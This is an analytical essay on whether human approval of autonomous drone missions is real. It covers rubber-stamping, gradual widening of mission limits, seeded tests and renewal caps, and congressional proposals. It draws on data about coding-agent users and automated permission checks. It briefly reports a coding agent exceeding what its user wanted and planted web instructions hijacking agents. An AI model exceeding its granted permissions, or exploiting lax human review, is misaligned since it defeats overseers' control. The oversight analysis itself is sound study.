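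The percentage alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are harmless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that the program presents before it starts work, so they are plainly willing to say no when a request describes a whole piece of work and they can see where it is going. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a general to approve a mission rather than forty separate attacks. However, a programmer may reject a plan simply because she wants a different feature, and doing so delays her by a minute, while a general who rejects a mission may have infantry waiting.

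Anthropic also ran a test in which a research firm hired 1,053 people to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The testers had less reason than most people to be careful, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Neither point explains why people did worse as the session went on, since the stakes had not changed. Unless the testers with the longest sessions were careless from the start, repetition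 probably wore down their attention. The West Point experiment, with ten rounds in 12 minutes, was too short to show such an effect.

### From approving to watching

Many users stop approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let the program run without asking in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the program more often, as Blockchain.News noted. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work the program does in response to a message), compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

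Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed. The interruptions support that reading, since somebody who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But they do not show that people catch as much with the new method as with the old one. A beginner who dislikes a command can refuse it when asked, so she has no need to interrupt. If, hypothetically, a turn included ten requests and she refused 3 per cent of them, she would refuse at least one in about 26 per cent of turns, nearly three times as often as the experienced user interrupts.

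Other explanations could account for some of the trend. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users gradually changing the default settings, under which the program asks about every action. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the program enough to keep using it. The Decoder played down the increase in interruptions, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could reflect better software or laxer supervision.

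The figures suggest that some people stopped paying attention while others moved to monitoring. The seeded test caught people who were still approving commands one at a time but had mostly stopped reading them. The interruptions came increasingly from people who no longer approved each command. A supervisor who insists on approving every step is therefore not necessarily more careful than one who monitors, which counts against the idea that the general would exercise more judgment by approving forty attacks separately.

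Users also widen their permissions in ways that are easy to overlook. By June 2026 about half of those who ran the program from a command line had written standing rules that let it use certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Only 5 per cent of users had allowed every command, but another 43 per cent had allowed something like "any Python program", which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Some of these users surely understood that. The others approved what looked like one tool and in effect gave up the limits, which is envelope creep through a single rule.

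The automatic check, which became the default for most individual subscribers in August, can also misjudge consent. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases where the program had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check let 17 per cent through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The user might have given a vague instruction, such as "clean up" a set of changes, or approved a similar action earlier. The general's staff could make the same mistake on the tenth night by treating her nine earlier signatures as consent to whatever is on the tenth page.

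Programmers have several advantages over the general. They can usually restore an earlier version of their files, and they can examine the finished code before anyone uses it. Most of their time pressure comes from their own impatience. Adversaries do plant instructions in web pages to hijack software agents, but the computer is not under physical attack. Most importantly, programmers can stop the agent whenever they like, while the general's staff expect to lose contact with the drones soon after launch.

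## Testing whether approval is real, and keeping limits from widening

The general may lose contact with her drones minutes after launch, so her headquarters has to test her approvals before launch or learn from them afterwards. Ordinary records would be enough for most of this if they showed how many requests she received, how long she spent on each, what she refused, and the limits on every page she signed.

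### The most time a request could have had

The easiest thing to calculate is an upper limit on attention:

minutes per request = officials × hours × 60 ÷ requests

Suppose ten approving officials receive 1,000 requests in 24 hours. If they work without rest, they have 14,400 minutes between them, or at most 14.4 minutes for each request. If they work 12-hour shifts, the limit falls to 7.2 minutes.

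This calculation can show that a claimed review was impossible. If each check takes half an hour, ten people cannot have checked 1,000 sites in a day. But it cannot confirm that a review took place, because officials with an hour for each request may have spent it on something else. An average of 14.4 minutes per request could also mean that officials spent one minute on each of 900 requests and more than two hours on each of the other 100. A log of each decision is therefore much more useful than a total, although, as in Utah, it gives only an upper limit on reading time.

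Review time per attack is a better measure for lists of targets than for mission envelopes. When the general reviews a plan for forty attacks, she would sensibly spend her time on the few questions they all share, such as when the farm traffic starts and how often the software mistakes a lorry for a reload truck. A 30-minute review averages 45 seconds per attack, which sounds careless even if she had enough time for those questions. For a mission envelope, it makes more sense to list the shared questions and ask whether she had time to get an answer to each.

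### What a 98 per cent approval rate can mean

If an official approves every sound request, the approval rate depends on two things:

approval rate = 1 − (share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests caught)

An approval rate alone proves little about whether an official is judging the requests. Suppose three officials each receive 1,000 requests and approve 980, or 98 per cent. The first received 20 bad requests and refused them all. The second received 50 bad requests, refused 20 and approved the other 30. The third refused every fiftieth request without reading any of them, in order to look conscientious. If 50 of the third official's requests were bad, about 49 of them were approved.

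Comparing officials is more informative if a computer assigns the requests at random. If one official then refuses 6 per cent of 1,000 requests and a colleague refuses 1 per cent of another 1,000, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, and at least one of them is misjudging requests, though the comparison wouldn't show which. Utah's figures did not come from fully random assignment, because police officers could wait for a judge they preferred.

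### Seeded tests

A seeded test solves that problem, because the testers know which requests are bad. They might take a sound plan and move the rectangle over a market town, or attach a casualty estimate from a different district. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose the general catches 30 defective plans out of 30. An official who missed one bad plan in ten would still get a perfect score about 4 per cent of the time, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.042. The highest miss rate that remains plausible after a perfect score on *n* tests, with 95 per cent confidence, is

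1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 tests this gives 9.5 per cent, so the general's true miss rate is probably below about 10 per cent. One miss in 30 would raise the limit to about 15 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, she would need a perfect score on 299 tests, which is more than most commanders could take in a whole posting.

An official who refuses everything would also score 30 out of 30 on the bad plans, so the testers have to include sound plans and count how many of those the official rejects. If the general refuses 27 of 30 bad plans and 3 of 30 sound ones, the plans' merits clearly affect her answer, but they don't if she refuses three of each.

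The defects also have to resemble the ones that matter. Anyone would refuse a plan to bomb a hospital, so catching that defect is little evidence that she would notice a ten-year-old record or a casualty threshold that adds up to eighty deaths. Some tests should come late in a series of renewals, because the people testing Anthropic's coding program caught far fewer dangerous commands after approving 50 harmless requests.

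The main drawbacks of testing are the time it takes and the trust it erodes. If the general signs one plan a night and meets one test a week, 30 tests take about seven months. Headquarters could get an answer sooner by pooling the results of several generals, but the average might be good even if one of them fails half the tests. A busy general will resent spending twenty minutes on a fake plan while a real one waits. And if she approves a defective plan, somebody must reliably stop it before the drones take off. Exercises avoid that danger, but she may be more careful in an exercise than at one in the morning in the third week of a battle.

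### How small increases add up

Creep needs a different calculation. If a limit grows by the same proportion *g* at each renewal, then after *n* renewals it has grown by a factor of

(1 + g)^n

If each renewal widens a limit by 5 per cent, twelve renewals widen it by about 80 per cent. The general's 600 square kilometres become about 1,080, her six-hour window becomes ten and three-quarter hours, and her threshold of two expected deaths per attack becomes 3.6. If all three grow together, their product becomes about 5.8 times as large.

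Comparing each request only with the last approval cannot show how far the limits have widened over many renewals. At the twelfth renewal, the general's staff show her that the area was 1,026 square kilometres last time and would be 1,077 tonight. Even a rule capping each increase at 10 per cent would let the area grow without limit.

Capping renewals relative to the original limit works better. If no renewal may exceed that limit by more than 25 per cent, the general can approve an area of up to 750 square kilometres. The fourth renewal reaches 729 and is allowed. The fifth would reach 766, so she cannot sign it. She has to keep the current area or ask a more senior official to decide on the total increase.

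The cap should also apply to the combined change. If three limits each rise by the full 25 per cent, their product nearly doubles (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95). A 25 per cent cap on the product would block the general's second renewal, which would bring the combined increase to 34 per cent.

Staff can evade any such rule by calling the fifth renewal a new mission and restarting the count. If they did this at the fifth and tenth steps, the area would still be 80 per cent larger after the twelfth, and nobody would have broken the cap. They may also ask for a larger rectangle than they need on the first night, to leave themselves room. A cap on numbers also doesn't stop words from changing meaning, as "activated against" did over North Vietnam. To catch that, somebody has to compare what the drones attacked in the first week with what they attacked in the tenth.

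### Safeguards before the signature

Seven safeguards might help, but they address different problems, and no armed force seems to have published a trial of any of them for mission approvals. The ratings below are therefore based on reasoning and on the cases already described.

| Safeguard | Against rubber-stamping | Against envelope creep |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry without automatic renewal | Little | Some, if the renewal form shows the total change |
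| Review against the first envelope | Little | Strong |
| A second official | Strong, if independent | Little |
| Written reasons | Some | Some |
| An independent challenger | Strong, if protected | Some |
| Rules for restoring withdrawn permissions | Little | Strong, for one route |
| A minimum decision time | Very little | None |

When an approval ends at a fixed time, someone has to decide whether to continue it. Kennedy never faced that decision over the nuclear instructions he inherited. The drawback is a possible gap in authority, with the drones grounded at 08:00 while the launchers are still firing. Each renewal is also a chance to ask for more, which makes the interval hard to choose. If each renewal raised a limit by 5 per cent, a month of nightly renewals would make it more than four times as large, while four weekly renewals would add 22 per cent. Frequent renewals also encourage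 people to sign without reading. A short expiry could therefore make limits widen faster unless each renewal is compared with the original limits.

**Review against the first envelope.** Comparing each renewal with the first envelope is probably the easiest safeguard. The renewal form needs three columns, for the first, most recent and proposed limits. James Lay gave Eisenhower a similar comparison in 1958. The review fails if the official sees the total change and signs without thinking, or if the first envelope was already faulty, as Eisenhower's nuclear instructions arguably were by the time Johnson approved them.

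If one official catches half of all bad requests, two who work independently should let only a quarter through. But if the same ten people must examine each of the 1,000 requests twice, they have at most 7.2 minutes for each review instead of 14.4. Suppose the rush reduces each person's catch rate from 50 to 30 per cent. The pair then lets through 49 per cent of bad requests (0.7 × 0.7), barely better than the 50 per cent let through by one official with more time. To stay independent, the second official should see the evidence and record a view before learning what the first decided, and should preferably answer to a different commander.

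The case for a second person gets stronger as software takes over planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that many planners with different expertise work on a conventional plan and check one another. A program may use the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. A headquarters that replaces its planners with a program loses those checks, which nobody had written down as safeguards.

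Writing a few sentences to justify an approval takes perhaps five minutes. For 1,000 requests, that adds up to more than 83 hours, so requiring written reasons suits broad missions much better than long target lists. The reasons also help at the next renewal. If the general wrote on the first night that the farmland was acceptable because the villages were empty, whoever reads the tenth request can ask whether they are still empty. The usual problem is boilerplate, and a language model can now write a fluent justification for any plan. It would help to ask for something harder to copy, such as the best argument against the plan and the fact that would make the general withdraw her approval.

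**An independent challenger** would argue for refusal, like the outside advisers who now take part in the surveillance court's yearly cases. The challenger needs access to the same intelligence, enough experience to find the weak point, and a career that does not depend on the general. Few officers meet all three conditions, and fewer still are available at one in the morning. The general will soon stop listening to a challenger who objects every night, and a challenger who wants to be liked may raise only small points. Headquarters could run seeded tests on the challenger as well.

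Software could do some of the challenger's work with little effort, such as searching public maps and websites for schools inside every proposed rectangle. Such a search would probably have found the school in Minab. But "no objections found" is also automated advice, and a general who receives it every night may stop looking for objections herself.

**Restoring withdrawn permissions.** Suppose the drones hit a farm lorry, and the general removes reload trucks from the permitted targets. Two weeks later, her staff put them back in an ordinary renewal. Reviewers comparing the renewal with the first envelope would find no widening, because that envelope included reload trucks. A restored permission should therefore be treated as a new one and approved by someone at least as senior as the person who withdrew it. The approver should first see what caused the mistake and evidence that the fix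 works. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software now mistakes fewer than one lorry in fifty for a reload truck, testers would need 149 encounters with lorries and no errors.

That could take weeks, and the enemy's reload trucks would be safe in the meantime. Commanders who know that restoring a permission is slow may also hesitate to withdraw it. A short suspension that any senior officer can order and that ends after, say, 72 hours would reduce this problem, but permissions might again return unexamined. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, has the opposite worry about AI planning tools. He told the magazine that the challenge will be to loosen restrictions in time as the software improves. Setting out in advance what evidence would restore a permission addresses both concerns better than leaving the decision to how people at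 headquarters feel at the time.

### Five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt, presumably including those that ships use against incoming missiles.

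ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds. One of the two studies it cites for this tested how quickly people in a laboratory understood traffic scenes from an automated car, and deciding whether a truck is carrying rockets is likely to take longer.

The proposal also conflicts with ARI's own account of the Patriot shootdowns. ARI writes that when a crew has ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual operation, because nobody can take in a recommendation and override it that quickly. The proposed window is only five seconds. ARI does call this a conservative minimum, and says operators also need training, clear displays and a command culture that expects them to question the machine.

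The five-second minimum is a very weak test of judgment. One official could comply with it and approve 1,000 attacks in 84 minutes. The 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described are four times as long as it requires.

More importantly, it would change the default. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot wait for a person's answer, so the general could not lawfully launch her mission without a waiver. She would have to justify removing the human decision, and Congress would hear about it. That is a gain, but it depends on how often commanders use the waiver. If "operational commanders" includes her, she could grant herself one every night, so the waiver would need an expiry date and its own review.

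ARI's second proposal might help the general more. Before the Pentagon signed a contract for an AI system, the supplier would have to document the system's training data, its failures in tests, and the uses for which it should not be fielded. The general could use that document to find out whether anyone had tested the drones on farm lorries. She would know more about what she was approving, but the proposal would not prevent creep.

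### The 2027 defence bill

Some reporting rules are already law. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last.

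However, the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends the waiver past that date, so a one-year waiver could last five years without another required notice. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update for every extension, and regular updates for waivers with no end date, which would directly address creep. But the notices concern weapons reviews, so the general's tenth renewal would not trigger one.

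The House and Senate have each drafted broader rules for fiscal year 2027. The House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy, including procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an autonomous use of force. It would also extend the rules to software that plans operations, develops targets or recommends attacks, which Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover. Naming the responsible commander might discourage rubber-stamping, since people tend to read more carefully when they may have to explain their approval to an inquiry, but it would not help a commander who has only ten minutes to decide and a misleading casualty estimate to work from.

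The Senate committee's text is more detailed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to let an operator supervise them, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and these requirements are meant to make it more specific.

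Most of them apply to the machine and its operator, not to the official who approves the mission. A way to stop the drones is also little use while the enemy is jamming the link. An inspector could use the target-selection records to detect creep, for example by finding that "reload trucks" meant something wider in the tenth week than in the first. But someone would have to make that comparison, and neither chamber's text appears to require it or to provide for seeded tests. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section on oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement, which could expose reinterpretation if it makes officials report both the rules and how they apply them.

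The Senate text assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Designing seeded tests for generals would probably require the same kind of staff.

Neither text has become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating it, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 the same month (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate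 committee's draft, and Congress had not finished the bill by early December. The final wording may differ a great deal from both versions.

If Congress does write detailed rules, Basumallik and colleagues suggest they could expire after one or two years, so that legislators would have to revisit them. This safeguard has the same weakness as an expiring mission approval. A busy Congress could renew the rules each year inside a very long bill without anyone comparing them with the first version.

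### A new command and the UN talks

The stated purpose of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, as quoted by Vincent, is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly and to win the "cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than whatever the enemy loses or spends to stop them. So far it includes nothing about who approves missions or how their limits may change. The command could be a natural place to develop rules for both, since its staff would see how every service uses its drones.

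Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. The Senate committee's bill would set up a similar robotics command whose responsibilities would include training and doctrine, and Congress could use that role to require a standard renewal form or regular seeded tests. Congress may not get the chance, because under the memo that sets the command's deadlines, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. An officer of that rank needs Senate confirmation, so senators could at least ask the nominee how the command would notice that a mission's limits had doubled.

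Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty. A new treaty would bind only the governments that ratified it, and ratification usually takes years.

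The group's 2023 report already advised governments to limit, when necessary, the types of target an autonomous weapon may engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. This list is close to the definition of a mission envelope. If governments followed the advice, a commander could not lawfully release a weapon with no limits. But the general's plan has limits of every kind on the list, so she could follow the advice on the first night and still widen the limits each time she renewed the mission.
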